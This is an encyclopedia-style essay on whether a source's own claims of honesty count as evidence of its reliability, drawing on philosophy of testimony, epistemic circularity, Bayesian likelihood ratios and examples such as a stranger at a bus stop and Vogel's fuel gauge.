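# Whether a source's own claims of honesty are evidence of its reliability

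## What it means for a source to be honest and reliable

A self-attestation is a statement by a source that it is honest or reliable. The source may be a person, an institution, an instrument that displays "self-test passed", or an AI system. Philosophers treat such statements as a kind of testimony, which is anything a source tells a listener that the listener might take as a reason for belief. Unlike most testimony, a self-attestation is about the source's own honesty or reliability, so a listener who already doubted either must decide what, if anything, the statement adds.

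Suppose a traveller in an unfamiliar town asks a man at a bus stop which road leads to the hospital. He tells her to take the road on the left and adds, "I always tell the truth." She has never met him, and nobody else is around. Should his remark make her more confident in the directions, less confident, or neither?

Apart from the remark, her position is ordinary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, hearers can seldom check a speaker's sincerity or reliability in a normal conversation, yet they depend on people who can lie, make mistakes and express themselves poorly.

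Some philosophers hold that a source's claim to be honest is worthless as evidence because it is circular. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, thought it ridiculous to settle a doubt about a man's honesty by asking the man. Others treat the claim as evidence whose strength a listener can calculate, or as an assurance, meaning an offer to take responsibility for the truth of what one says. Economists add that the claim counts only when the speaker would lose something by making it falsely. It is also common to distrust people who insist on their honesty.

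### Honesty, competence and accuracy

A speaker who says "I always tell the truth" can mean that he is honest, saying only what he believes, or that he is accurate, so that whatever he says is true. He can vouch for his honesty fairly well, since people usually know when they are lying, but he is badly placed to vouch for his accuracy because he would have to know about mistakes he has not noticed. An honest speaker's accuracy depends on his competence, which is the share of his beliefs on a subject that are right.

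The distinction between competence and honesty dates back to at least 1651, when Thomas Hobbes described faith in a person as having no doubt about his "ability to know the truth" or about his "honesty in not deceiving" (quoted in Tollefsen 2009, *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony*). Either can fail without the other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a case in which competence fails. A driver rests in a parked car with her eyes closed and hears someone nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. She has some reason to believe the descriptions until she opens her eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold and isn't facing the road. She loses that reason even if he sincerely believes what he says.

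Goldman also points out that a listener can often check a speaker's competence without knowing the answer to the question at issue. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Sincerity is harder for others to check, which is partly why a speaker might think it worth asserting.

A speaker can also be accurate without being honest. Philosophers of testimony discuss a schoolteacher who privately rejects the theory of evolution but teaches it correctly from the textbook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* classifies such a teacher as insincere because she says what she does not believe or has no justification for believing.

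Fallis (2008), in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, traces false claims to honest mistakes (misinformation), an intention to deceive (disinformation), or indifference to whether the claim is true. His example of indifference is the comedian Stephen Colbert, who encouraged his viewers to edit Wikipedia's entry on African elephants to say that the population had tripled in six months. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, but someone indifferent to the truth does not, so what he says may bear no relation to the facts.

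A calculation shows how honesty and competence combine. Suppose that a speaker answers yes-or-no questions. She says what she believes 95% of the time, and 80% of her beliefs are right. Suppose also that she is as likely to lie about a matter she has right as about one she has wrong. She can then end up saying something true in two ways:

- She is sincere and her belief is right: 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.
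- She lies and her belief is wrong, so that the lie happens to be the true answer: 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

The total is 0.77, so she says something true 77% of the time. In general, if h is the rate of sincerity and c the rate of correct belief, the share of true answers is hc + (1 − h)(1 − c).

According to the formula, if the speaker in the example became perfectly honest, her share of true answers would rise from 77% to 80%. If she instead kept telling occasional lies but came to know everything, it would rise to 95%. So a listener who accepted "I always tell the truth" as proven, in the sense that she is honest, could expect her answers to be true three percentage points more often. Honesty improves accuracy most when a speaker's beliefs are usually right. It makes no difference when they are no better than a coin toss, and it reduces accuracy when they are usually wrong.

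The example is simplified. When a question has many possible answers, someone who lies about a mistaken belief will usually give another false answer, and the total falls towards 76%. If the insincere 5% of answers are careless guesses that are right half the time, the total is 78.5%. The example also assumes that lies are spread evenly, which is a more serious simplification. Liars mostly lie when they have something to gain, so a person who is sincere 95% of the time overall may be sincere much less often on the one question the listener cares about.

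### Reliability as a proportion

In everyday speech, a reliable source is one that people can depend on, which covers both honesty and competence. Epistemologists use a more exact notion that owes much to the American philosopher Alvin Goldman. In his 1979 theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Fricker explains in *Unreliable Testimony* that reliability here means a high percentage of true beliefs, but less than 100. Goldman didn't require 100 percent because he wanted to allow that a justified belief can be false.

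The same idea applies to claims as well as beliefs. Fallis counts an information source as reliable if most of the information in it is accurate. But "most" covers both 51% and 99%, and for many purposes a listener needs to know where in that range a source falls. It is more useful to define reliability as the proportion of a source's claims, within a stated class, that are true. On this definition, a lie and an honest mistake count equally against a source, and a lie that happens to be true counts in its favour. Honesty affects reliability only by changing how many of the source's claims are true.

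How much a source can teach people matters, as well as the proportion of its claims that are true. Goldman distinguishes reliability from power, which Fallis describes as how much knowledge people can acquire from a source. Suppose that a listener has 100 questions. One adviser answers ten of them, all correctly, and declines the rest. Another answers all 100 and gets 85 right. The first is more reliable (100% against 85%), but the second gives the listener 75 more truths, along with 15 errors. Which adviser is better depends on how much harm an error would do. A patient asking about drug interactions may want the first, and someone planning a holiday may want the second.

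Fallis applies this to Wikipedia, which he thinks may be slightly less reliable than the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but much more powerful, and he argues that in many circumstances the gain in power outweighs the loss in reliability. Goldman's account of expertise has a similar requirement. On his view, an expert must possess a substantial body of truths in the field and be able to reach true answers to new questions, not just avoid a few falsehoods that most people believe.

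The distinction matters when a source vouches for itself, because a source can stay reliable by saying very little. It could truthfully claim never to have told you anything false, even if it had never told you anything useful.

### Which claims to count

Suppose someone has checked 200 of a source's claims and found that 180 were true, so its reliability is 90%. Suppose also that 150 of those claims were trivial, such as the day of the week or the name of the street outside, and that all 150 were true. Then only 30 of the 50 substantive claims were true, and the source's reliability on those is 60%. Both figures are correct, but a listener with a substantive question should use the 60% figure.

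Any proportion depends on a reference class, the set of claims being counted. What the man at the bus stop says can be sorted into many such classes: everything he has ever said, everything he has said to strangers, his directions, his directions in this town, and his remarks about himself. His rate of truth may be different in each. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes how a listener might justify believing a speaker: he, or people like him, have generally been reliable in the past about things like this, so he is probably reliable now. The argument is sensible, but "people like him" and "things like this" leave the choice of class open, and the conclusion can change with that choice.

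Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Richard Feldman used it in 1985 against theories that define justification by reliability. Any particular belief comes from a process that one can describe broadly (vision) or narrowly (vision at dusk, without glasses, of a moving animal), and the theories did not specify which description to use. Part of the disagreement is over which uses of a method to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* contrasts global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a method, with local reliability, which covers situations closely linked to the one in hand. No solution is generally accepted.

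In practice a listener can do fairly well by grouping claims by subject, difficulty and what the speaker stands to gain, since these affect whether the claims are true. For example, most studies of Wikipedia's accuracy had looked at a single subject area, and Fallis suggests comparing across subjects, since it is plausible that Wikipedia is more accurate on science and current events than on philosophy.

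A narrower class, though, contains fewer checked claims. A score of 18 out of 20 is also 90%, but it is a much less certain guide than 180 out of 200. If the claims are true or false independently of one another, the usual 95% confidence interval for the source's underlying rate runs from about 68% to 99% for 18 out of 20, and from about 85% to 94% for 180 out of 200. A source that is right only three times in four will still score 18 or better out of 20 about one time in eleven, so among a few dozen such sources several will have excellent short records. A listener who has to act on a short record can calculate the source's expected reliability by averaging the rates it might have, weighting each by its probability.

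The word "always" means that one false claim refutes "I always tell the truth" as a statement about accuracy, while a run of true claims confirms it only slowly. A source that is right 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20 right. If the listener asks how reliable the man is about his own honesty in particular, she has a sample of one, because he keeps making the same statement, and a hundred repetitions of it are all true or all false.

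### Misleading by silence

The proportion of a source's claims that are true also does not reflect what the source leaves out. A car dealer might make ten true statements about a car, on topics such as its mileage, tyres and service history, and believe them all, but not mention that the gearbox is failing. By the definitions above, he has been honest, in the sense of saying what he believes, and his reliability is 100%, but the buyer still gets a false impression of the car. The philosopher Robert Audi, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that a speaker must in some sense select what to attend to, and can mislead in doing so.

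Palermos (2023), in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, offers a way to measure the omission. He borrows two quantities from the statistics of classification:

- Precision is the number of true positives divided by all the positives that a source reports. A source with high precision is seldom wrong when it says that something is there.
- Recall is the number of true positives divided by all the positives that exist. A source with high recall seldom misses anything.

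If the task is to identify the car's faults, the dealer's recall is zero, because he has reported none of them. Palermos argues that epistemologists have looked almost entirely at precision because they were interested in whether someone knows a given fact, and that they have neglected the goal of knowing most or all facts of some kind.

Medical testing shows that the difference can be large. Palermos cites two studies of rapid antigen tests for COVID-19. One test detected 40% of infected people without symptoms and the other detected about 71%, although a positive result from either was quite likely to be correct. He applies the same reasoning to news media. A newspaper could print only true stories, correctly identify every rumour it discussed as false, and still serve as propaganda by ignoring most of the relevant facts.

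Omissions may well be more common than false statements in sources that have a reputation to protect, since an omission leaves no false sentence for anyone to point to. Fallis reports that several studies of Wikipedia found incomplete entries to be a more serious problem than inaccurate ones. A source that says "I always tell the truth" can be right about that and still leave out important facts. Witnesses in many courts swear to tell the whole truth, which rules out such omissions as well as false statements.

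### Calibration

Many sources attach a degree of confidence to what they say. A doctor is "fairly sure", a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Such a source is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its success, so that claims it makes at 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. To test this, one sorts the claims by stated confidence and counts the true ones in each group. If a doctor has made 100 diagnoses at 80% confidence and 80 were right, she is calibrated at that level. If 60 were right, she is overconfident, and if 95 were right, underconfident. (Goldman mentions another use of the word, by the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher, for the way scientists judge a colleague's authority by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own.)

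Calibration and reliability are different properties, and a source can have either one without the other. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. An engineer who is right 95% of the time but describes every answer as certain is miscalibrated, yet most people would rather have advice from her than from a source like the forecaster. Calibration still helps people judge when to trust a source, because a calibrated source expresses less confidence in the claims that are more likely to be wrong.

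If "I always tell the truth" is a claim of accuracy, the man is claiming 100% confidence in everything he says, past and future, and hardly anyone is calibrated at that level. "I am right about four times in five" is a much weaker claim. A listener with a long record of the source's answers could check it, and would then know how much weight to put on the next answer. But a source can be calibrated over all its claims together and still be badly overconfident about one subject, such as medicine.

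### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

A record of past claims is not the only thing that bears on a source's honesty. People also learn from what a source does and says in front of them, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that a piece of evidence warrants. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 that a person is honest mean that honesty is three times as probable as dishonesty, which is a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The rule is then a single multiplication:

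odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is honest than if the person is not.

Suppose a buyer thinks a private seller of a used car is as likely to be honest as dishonest, so the odds of honesty are 1 to 1. The seller then volunteers that the gearbox is failing. Suppose 60% of honest sellers with such a car would do this and 10% of dishonest ones. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6, so the odds of honesty become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. The same result follows from counting 100 such sellers, 50 honest and 50 dishonest. Of these, 30 honest sellers and 5 dishonest ones mention the gearbox, so 30 of the 35 who mention it are honest.

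The starting point matters as much as the evidence. If a buyer first gave the seller only a 10% chance of being honest, or odds of 1 to 9, the same evidence would multiply her odds by six, just as it did for the more trusting buyer. Her odds would then be 6 to 9, a probability of 40%, so she would still think the seller was probably dishonest.

When the man at the bus stop says "I always tell the truth", the likelihood ratio depends on how often honest people volunteer that sentence to strangers and how often dishonest people do. If both say it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds that he is honest don't change, so the remark isn't evidence. If honest people say it more often, the traveller should trust him a little more. If dishonest people say it more often, the ratio is below 1 and she should trust him less.

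## The view that the claim is circular and proves nothing

Perhaps the traveller should ignore the man's claim to be honest. If she doubts his honesty, she has no more reason to believe this claim than anything else he says, and if she doesn't doubt it, she doesn't need the claim. Many people find this obvious, but philosophers have had trouble explaining exactly what is wrong with relying on such a claim, and some defend reasoning that looks very similar.

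### Reid's remark

Thomas Reid gave the classic statement of this view in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Essay VI, chapter 5. He wrote that if a man's honesty were called into question, "it would be ridiculous" to refer the matter to the man's own word.

Reid used the man as an analogy in criticising Descartes, who had supposed that a malignant being might have given him his senses, memory and reason to lead him astray. Descartes tried to remove this doubt by proving that God exists and is not a deceiver. In the modernised version of the essay published by Early Modern Texts, Reid objects that deceptive faculties could also deceive Descartes in this proof, and that if he may trust them there without a guarantee, he may as well trust them elsewhere. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) quotes Reid's objection to using reasoning to show that reasoning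 is reliable: "the very point in question is, whether reasoning may be trusted."

Reid thought that everyone trusts their own faculties, including sceptics whenever they argue, and that people have no choice because they have no other faculties with which to check them. He did not take this as a reason to distrust them. A stranger's honesty is different, since there are usually other ways to check it.

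The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains Reid's remark by saying that the man would of course claim to be honest whether he was or not. Reid makes a different complaint in the passage, that a listener must already trust the man in order to use his answer.

Either complaint can hold without the other. Imagine a village where dishonest people are superstitious about the question "Are you honest?" and always refuse to answer it. A visitor who knows this can ask a villager, hear "yes", and conclude that he is honest. Reid's complaint doesn't apply to her reasoning, because she relies on the fact that he answered and doesn't take his word for anything. In a village where everyone says "yes", the answer is useless to her however much she trusts the person who gives it.

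The objection that an honest man and a dishonest man would give the same answer means that the likelihood ratio is 1. This is a claim about how people behave, and it might be false. Whether or not it is, Reid's objection still applies to anyone who believes that a man is honest because he says so. Most of the philosophical debate has been about this kind of reasoning.

### Alston's account of circular support

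The American philosopher William Alston gave this kind of circularity its usual name, epistemic circularity. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. Suppose you look out of the window and believe you see a goldfinch. I can check by looking too, but then I am relying on my own eyes. I could set up a camera, but somebody has to look at the photograph, or at the output of any instrument that reads it.

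Suppose a researcher checks a large sample of perceptual beliefs, finds that 97% of them are true, and concludes that perception is reliable. She used perception in every check. Less direct arguments also rely on perception. For example, people sometimes argue that perception must be reliable because it lets us predict and control events, and because different observers agree. We learn that a prediction came true by looking, and we learn that observers agree by listening to them.

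Alston calls an argument epistemically circular when a person has to rely on its conclusion, at least in practice, in order to accept its premises. He distinguishes this from logical circularity, in which the conclusion is also one of the premises. The researcher concludes that perception is reliable from premises about goldfinches, trees and so on, so her argument is not logically circular. It is epistemically circular because she is entitled to those premises only if she can trust perception, and she would eventually have to say so if someone kept challenging them.

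If a listener who believes "I am honest" on the speaker's word spells out her reasoning, she has to say: he says that he is honest; what he says is true; therefore he is honest. This argument is circular because, when "I am honest" is the only statement at issue, the premise that what he says is true restates the conclusion.

Alston holds that epistemically circular arguments can give someone a good reason to believe their conclusions. Suppose that seeming to see a goldfinch is enough to justify believing that one is there, as long as nothing counts against it. Then a researcher can be justified in believing premises based on perception without first having a reason to think that perception is reliable, and those premises can support the conclusion that it is.

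Alston defends the supposition with a regress argument. If seeming to see a goldfinch is not enough without a reason to think that such experiences are reliable, it is unclear why the experience and that reason would be enough without a further reason to think that the combination is reliable. The same problem arises once that further reason is added. At some point a condition has to be enough by itself, and he sees no reason why it should not be the first one.

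He does allow that a circular argument can't persuade someone who doubts perception so thoroughly that she doesn't rely on it even in practice, because she will doubt the premises too. It can only help someone who already relies on her senses. She may come to accept explicitly what she had taken for granted, or, if she has been wondering whether she has good reason to trust her senses, the argument can assure her that she does. In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he added that crystal-ball gazers can use the same defence. If crystal balls are reliable, then a track record compiled by gazing into them can show that they are. This kind of argument doesn't help someone decide which sources to trust, because it is equally available to good and bad ones.

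An honest man and a swindler who both say "I am honest" give the listener the same argument. The honest man's premises may be good and the swindler's bad, but the listener cannot tell which man she is talking to.

Alston's leniency is also easier to accept for perception than for a stranger. He calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to rely on the source itself. He thinks perception and memory are plausibly basic. The man at the bus stop is not a basic source, because the traveller can check his directions by taking the road on the left and seeing whether it leads to a hospital.

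### Roxanne and her fuel gauge

The best-known example of circular support comes from Jonathan Vogel's paper *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to believe it is reliable and no other way of knowing how much fuel she has. In Barnett's version, the gauge reads "full" on the first day, so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼", so she believes the tank is a quarter full and counts another success. After ten days the gauge has a perfect record, and she concludes that it is reliable.

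She has not checked the gauge, because her notes would still show ten successes out of ten if the needle had been stuck on "full" or had swung about at random. To test it, she could fill the tank at a petrol station and see how much it took. If the gauge reads a quarter full, a 50-litre tank should take about 37.5 litres, and the gauge is wrong if the tank takes only 12.

Vogel meant the example as an objection to theories like Goldman's, which hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge is reliable, and so are Roxanne's eyesight and her habit of generalising from a good sample. The theory therefore seems to imply that she comes to know her gauge is reliable. Vogel thought this was plainly wrong, so the theory must be wrong too.

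People reason similarly about each other. Someone says of a colleague, "He has never lied to me", and means that she has believed everything he told her. Unless she has independently confirmed some of it, she is only reporting how often she believed him.

### Bootstrapping and self-verification

Roxanne builds a track record for the gauge by checking its readings against themselves, a procedure philosophers call bootstrapping. A fuel gauge's readings are only about fuel, so they can be used to argue for its reliability only in this way. A person can also say that he is reliable, and a listener who concludes that he is reliable because he says so is using self-verification.

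Barnett illustrates self-verification with a traveller called Raymond, who is visiting an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights always answer yes-or-no questions correctly, knaves always answer them incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond meets an islander, not knowing which kind he is, and asks, "Are you a knight?" The islander says yes, and Raymond believes him.

Self-verification looks even worse than bootstrapping because it takes less work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who wonders whether to trust a guru. She could bootstrap, accepting each of his teachings because he taught it and then counting up the truths. Or she could use self-verification and just accept his statement that he is reliable. If she can't learn anything from the first method, it is hard to see how she could from the second.

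But Raymond's question, unlike Roxanne's procedure, could have produced an unwelcome answer. A fool says "no" half the time, and a "no" would prove that the islander was a fool, because a knight would truthfully say "yes" and a knave would falsely say "yes". So the question does test for fools, though weakly, but it can't distinguish knaves from knights.

The philosopher Keith DeRose used this difference in 1992 to defend Descartes. He argued that someone who examines a faculty by using it could discover that it is unreliable, so finding that the faculty supports itself isn't worthless. Barnett replies that this doesn't help with the doubt Descartes had. Descartes worried that a demon had made his reason systematically wrong, and we would expect a systematically wrong faculty to report falsely that it is reliable.

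An ordinary liar has a motive to say yes when someone asks whether he is honest, so he resembles a knave more than a fool, who answers at random. The question may therefore catch a few confused or unusually candid people, but it is least likely to catch the people the listener is worried about.

### Tests that cannot fail

One explanation of what has gone wrong in these cases is that a test can't support a claim if it has no chance of failing. Michael Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), argued that the problem with bootstrapping is that it permits "no-lose" investigations, which might support a claim but, as the investigator can tell in advance, could never count against it. Roxanne, for example, could have written down her conclusion before she first looked at the gauge.

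On a related view, a belief is knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false. Roxanne's belief that her gauge is reliable fails this condition, because she would hold it even if the gauge were unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a guru would likewise tell his followers he was reliable even if he were not. It adds that the condition is unpopular, partly because it rules out some ordinary knowledge that people gain by generalising from experience.

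Some self-checks can expose an unreliable source. Goldman pointed out that if eyesight were unreliable at random, people would see many things that contradicted each other and would soon stop trusting it. Roxanne's gauge can't be exposed this way because each reading is about a different day and she has nothing to compare it with. Much the same is true of a single sentence such as "I always tell the truth."

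The no-lose explanation accounts well for the feeling that Roxanne is cheating. It works less well for Raymond, because the answer to his question could have counted against the islander, and Raymond still seems wrong to believe it outright. It also doesn't explain why Roxanne, if she had good reason each day to believe what the gauge read, shouldn't combine those beliefs and conclude that the gauge is reliable.

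### Trusting nothing without a reason

Another explanation is that Roxanne went wrong on the first day, when she believed that the tank was full. She had no reason to think the gauge was reliable, so she should not have believed any of its readings. Stewart Cohen stated a principle of this kind in 2002, that a source can give someone knowledge only if she knows the source is reliable. Under Barnett's version, "credibility requires apparent reliability", a person is justified in trusting a source only if she has prior justification for believing that it is reliable.

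The word "prior" matters because Cohen's principle, as he worded it, would let someone come to know at the same moment that the gauge is reliable and that the tank is full. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Roxanne could then go through the same steps and satisfy the principle at the end. The principle rules out her reasoning only if it requires a reason for trusting the gauge that is independent of the gauge's readings.

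If Barnett is right, a claim of honesty is no worse as evidence than other testimony. The traveller isn't justified in believing either "I always tell the truth" or "Take the road on the left" on the man's word unless she already has some reason to think him reliable. She may well have one, since she has probably asked for directions many times before and usually arrived. But that experience supports both statements, and the man's description of himself can't substitute for it.

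Someone might find this too strict and prefer to say that Roxanne was entitled to believe the readings, just not the conclusion that she drew from them. Barnett argues that this position is very hard to maintain. He sets out her reasoning in steps:

1. Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full on the first day.
2. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was correct on the first day.
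3. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge made no errors in ten days.
4. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable.

Anyone who accepts all four has to accept that Roxanne's bootstrapping worked. So someone who keeps the first but denies that result has to reject one of the others.

The second step looks hard to deny, since a gauge that reads "full" when the tank is full is correct. But the reasoning may still fail, because people can't always learn something new by drawing out what follows from their beliefs. Suppose you see a red wall. If the wall is red, it isn't a white wall with a red light shining on it. But if the two look the same to you, you can't rule out the red light just by reasoning from the colour you see. You must already have some other reason for ruling it out.

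Barnett accepts this about the wall but thinks it doesn't help. Even if your reason for ruling out the red light may not come from the belief that the wall is red, you still need some reason, because it makes no sense to believe that the wall is red and remain undecided about whether it is really white. In the same way, Roxanne can't sensibly believe that the tank is full, see that the gauge reads "full", and remain undecided about whether the gauge is correct today.

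A critic could reject the third step because small risks of error add up. A reader may have good reason to believe each sentence in a long book, and also to believe that the book contains a mistake. But ten gauge readings are too few for this to matter much. If Roxanne is 99.9% sure of each reading, she should be about 99% sure of all ten. It would also be arbitrary to say that she is entitled to believe the gauge on the first day but not on the sixth.

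The remaining step is the fourth, from a perfect record to reliability. A gauge that showed one of five possible readings at random would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million tries. If Roxanne believes that her gauge was right ten times in a row, she can't reasonably be undecided about whether it is reliable.

The argument shows that we must trust both the readings and the gauge or neither, but logic alone doesn't settle which. Barnett thinks the choice is easy, because his principle is plausible even apart from Roxanne's case. An unreliable gauge is quite likely to be wrong about today's fuel. To believe the reading, Roxanne has to dismiss the possibility that the gauge is unreliable and its reading is wrong, and nothing she knows entitles her to do so.

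### Circular support as the price of avoiding scepticism

James Van Cleve makes the opposite choice in *Is Knowledge Easy—or Impossible?* (2003), arguing that people have to accept some circular support because otherwise nobody would know anything.

The worry about circularity goes back to the sceptics of ancient Greece. If a person must establish that a source is reliable before she can know anything from it, she needs some known truths to test it against. But those truths must also come from a source, which she would have to test first. People have only a few basic ways of finding things out, so she would soon be relying on one she had already used. She could therefore never come to know anything.

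Alston reaches a similar result by a different argument. He considers someone who insists on proving that perception is reliable, that each premise of the proof is justified, that each premise of that further proof is justified, and so on. She will soon need the reliability of perception as a premise, which makes her argument logically circular. Alston compares this to tying things down with rope. A person can tie down any one belief as securely as she likes, but she can't also tie down the rope she used, and the rope that holds that one, all at once.

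These points are a strong objection to demanding independent proof that every source is reliable, including eyesight and memory. They do much less to support a man who says he is honest. Someone who refuses to use her senses until she has proved them reliable can't do anything, but if she only refuses to take a stranger's word about his own honesty, she can still look at a map, ask someone else or try the road. Van Cleve's argument shows that some circular support is unavoidable, but we can easily avoid relying on it to judge one stranger's honesty.

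Barnett tries to answer the sceptic without giving up his principle. He suggests that people may trust their own perception, memory and reasoning without first having a reason to think them reliable, but that they need such a reason to trust outside sources, such as gauges and other people. If this distinction is right, someone could use her eyes to learn that her eyes are good and still be wrong to take the islander's word that he is a knight. The suggestion is controversial. Reid held that people have a natural and proper tendency to believe what others tell them.

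### When reliability was not in doubt

In *Epistemic Circularity: Malignant and Benign* (2004), Michael Bergmann argues that circular reasoning is harmful when a person doubts the source's reliability or ought to doubt it, but harmless otherwise.

An example shows why he calls it harmful in cases of doubt. Suppose you come to suspect that your colour vision is faulty. The suspicion undermines your reasons for all your beliefs about colour. You can't recover them by looking at a tomato, noting that it is red and that it looks red, and counting the match as evidence that your colour vision is accurate, because you have also lost your reason for believing that the tomato is red.

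If nobody has raised such a doubt, you are already entitled to your beliefs about colour, and Bergmann sees no harm in using them to reach a general conclusion about your eyesight. A common objection is that Roxanne doesn't doubt her gauge but just doesn't know whether it is reliable, and her ten days of note-taking still seem worthless. So doubt can't fully explain what is wrong with circular reasoning.

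Even if Bergmann is right, his distinction does little to defend the statement "I am honest" as evidence. People mostly say it when somebody has questioned their honesty or is likely to, as when a suspect talks to a detective or a salesman to a hesitant customer. In Reid's example, too, the man's honesty has been called into question. Bergmann himself considers circular reasoning harmful in such cases.

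The claim also adds no evidence when no one doubts the speaker. Suppose a man who has been truthful with his wife for thirty years tells her, "You know I've always been honest with you." She is entitled to believe him because of those thirty years, which she knew about before he spoke. At most, his remark can get her to think about something she had taken for granted, as Alston allowed that a circular argument could.

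### A witness who says a great deal

Matthias Steup, in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* (2013), calls it dogmatic to trust a witness solely on the witness's say-so. But he allows a listener to use a rich body of the witness's testimony critically to judge whether the witness is reliable.

A courtroom example shows why the amount of testimony matters. Suppose a witness to a burglary testifies for two hours. She says where she was standing, when the last bus left, which lights were on, who walked past and what she did next. A juror who knows nothing else about the case can still check whether her story is consistent. If she says she read the number plate by the light of a street lamp, and an hour later says all the street lamps were out, the juror can tell from her testimony alone that something is wrong.

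Unlike Roxanne's procedure, this test can give a negative result. The more a witness says about connected matters, the more chances there are for one statement to conflict with another. The test is far from perfect, since a careful liar can prepare a consistent story and an honest person can misremember a street lamp. But staying consistent is harder for someone who is making things up as she goes, so it seems reasonable for the juror to give consistency some weight.

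The bare statement "I am honest" barely helps the juror judge the witness. It doesn't conflict with anything the witness has said about the street lamps, and repeating it after every answer wouldn't make her story any easier to check. If the juror believes her, it should be because of her two hours of detailed testimony.

So none of these replies gives much support to a claim of honesty by itself. Van Cleve's applies to sources people can't do without, Bergmann's applies when the listener already has grounds for trust, and Steup's requires much other testimony.

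### Sources that rate themselves

What a source says about itself can still matter, because a source can also speak against itself. The American philosopher David Lewis discussed this in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). Inductive methods are rules for drawing predictions from evidence, and Lewis considered using one to estimate the accuracy of various methods, including itself. He called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival was more accurate. He argued that nobody could fully trust a method that failed this condition.

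He compared such a method to a consumer magazine that reviews consumer magazines and recommends a rival above itself. A reader could not trust that magazine completely, because she would then have to trust its advice to follow the rival instead.

In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), Adam Elga spelled out the conflict in this example. Suppose one magazine tells its readers to buy only toaster X, but also to follow a second magazine's advice instead of its own. The second magazine tells them to buy only toaster Y. Readers cannot follow all of the first magazine's advice, because they would have to buy only X and also only Y. Elga concluded that a fundamental rule for forming beliefs must endorse itself to give consistent advice.

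Lewis's condition is easy to meet in practice. A magazine can admit that one in ten of its recommendations turns out badly and still rate itself above its rivals, as long as it judges that they do worse. A source that rates itself below another can also still be useful. A doctor who tells her patient that a specialist knows more about his rash has given him good advice. He can go on trusting her about other things, but he can't go on preferring her opinion about the rash to the specialist's.

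A source proves very little by vouching for itself. A swindler can call himself honest as easily as an honest man can. If each of five consumer magazines ranks itself alone in first place, at least four of them are wrong.

A source's statement about its own honesty can therefore be stronger evidence when it is unfavourable. If the man at the bus stop had said, "I don't always tell the truth", the traveller could no longer believe everything he said, because either that statement or another one would have to be false. His actual claim, that he always tells the truth, only leaves open the possibility that everything he says is true.

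## The view that the claim is evidence of measurable strength

Like the visitor to the superstitious village, the traveller can learn from what the man said without taking his word for it. She can treat "I always tell the truth" as behaviour, like a blush or a long pause. On this view, a claim of honesty is evidence exactly to the extent that its likelihood ratio differs from 1.

Suppose that 30% of honest people would say that they are honest after giving directions, and 20% of dishonest people would. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a listener who had thought the speaker as likely to be honest as not should raise her confidence in his honesty from 50% to 60% when he says it. If he had not said it, the ratio would have been 0.875, since 70% of honest people and 80% of dishonest people would leave it out, and her confidence should have dropped to about 47%. A claim of honesty can count in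 a speaker's favour only if leaving it out would count against him, at least slightly.

The 60% is her confidence in his honesty, but she needs to know which road is right. Suppose honest people in this town point to the right road 80% of the time and dishonest people 50% of the time. Her confidence in the directions should then have been 65% before the remark and 68% after it. The remark is evidence, but it makes little difference to which road she should take.

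### Expected reliability

A listener who doesn't know how reliable a source is can still work out how much weight to give its answers. Barnett considers a source that is equally likely to be 100% reliable or 50% reliable, which for a yes-or-no question means that it is either always right or just guessing. Its expected reliability, the weighted average of the two rates, is:

½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%

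Barnett argues that the listener's confidence in the source's answer should also be 75%, as long as she has no other evidence about the question and the source is equally prone to either wrong answer.

To see why she shouldn't be more confident than that, suppose she asks 1,000 questions and is 80% confident in each answer. She then expects about 800 to be right. A perfect source would get all 1,000 right and a guessing source about 500, so to expect 800 she must think there is a 60% chance that the source is perfect. But she started at 50% and hasn't checked any of the answers. Her mistake is a milder version of the one Roxanne made with her fuel gauge.

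People can make the same mistake with a source they know is good. In another of Barnett's examples, Charles has a barometer that is equally likely to be 95% or 100% reliable. Its expected reliability is 97.5%, so it is reasonable for him to believe its readings. But he treats each reading as certain, and after a hundred days he concludes that the barometer has never been wrong and must be perfect. A 95% reliable barometer would have misled him about five times without his noticing.

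When the listener does have other evidence about the question, she combines it with the source's answer by Bayes' rule. If the source is equally prone to error in both directions, then:

odds that the claim is true = odds before × expected reliability ÷ (1 − expected reliability)

For a source with an expected reliability of 75%, the multiplier is 3. If the source affirms something a reader thought had a 10% chance of being true, her odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

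### Knights and fools

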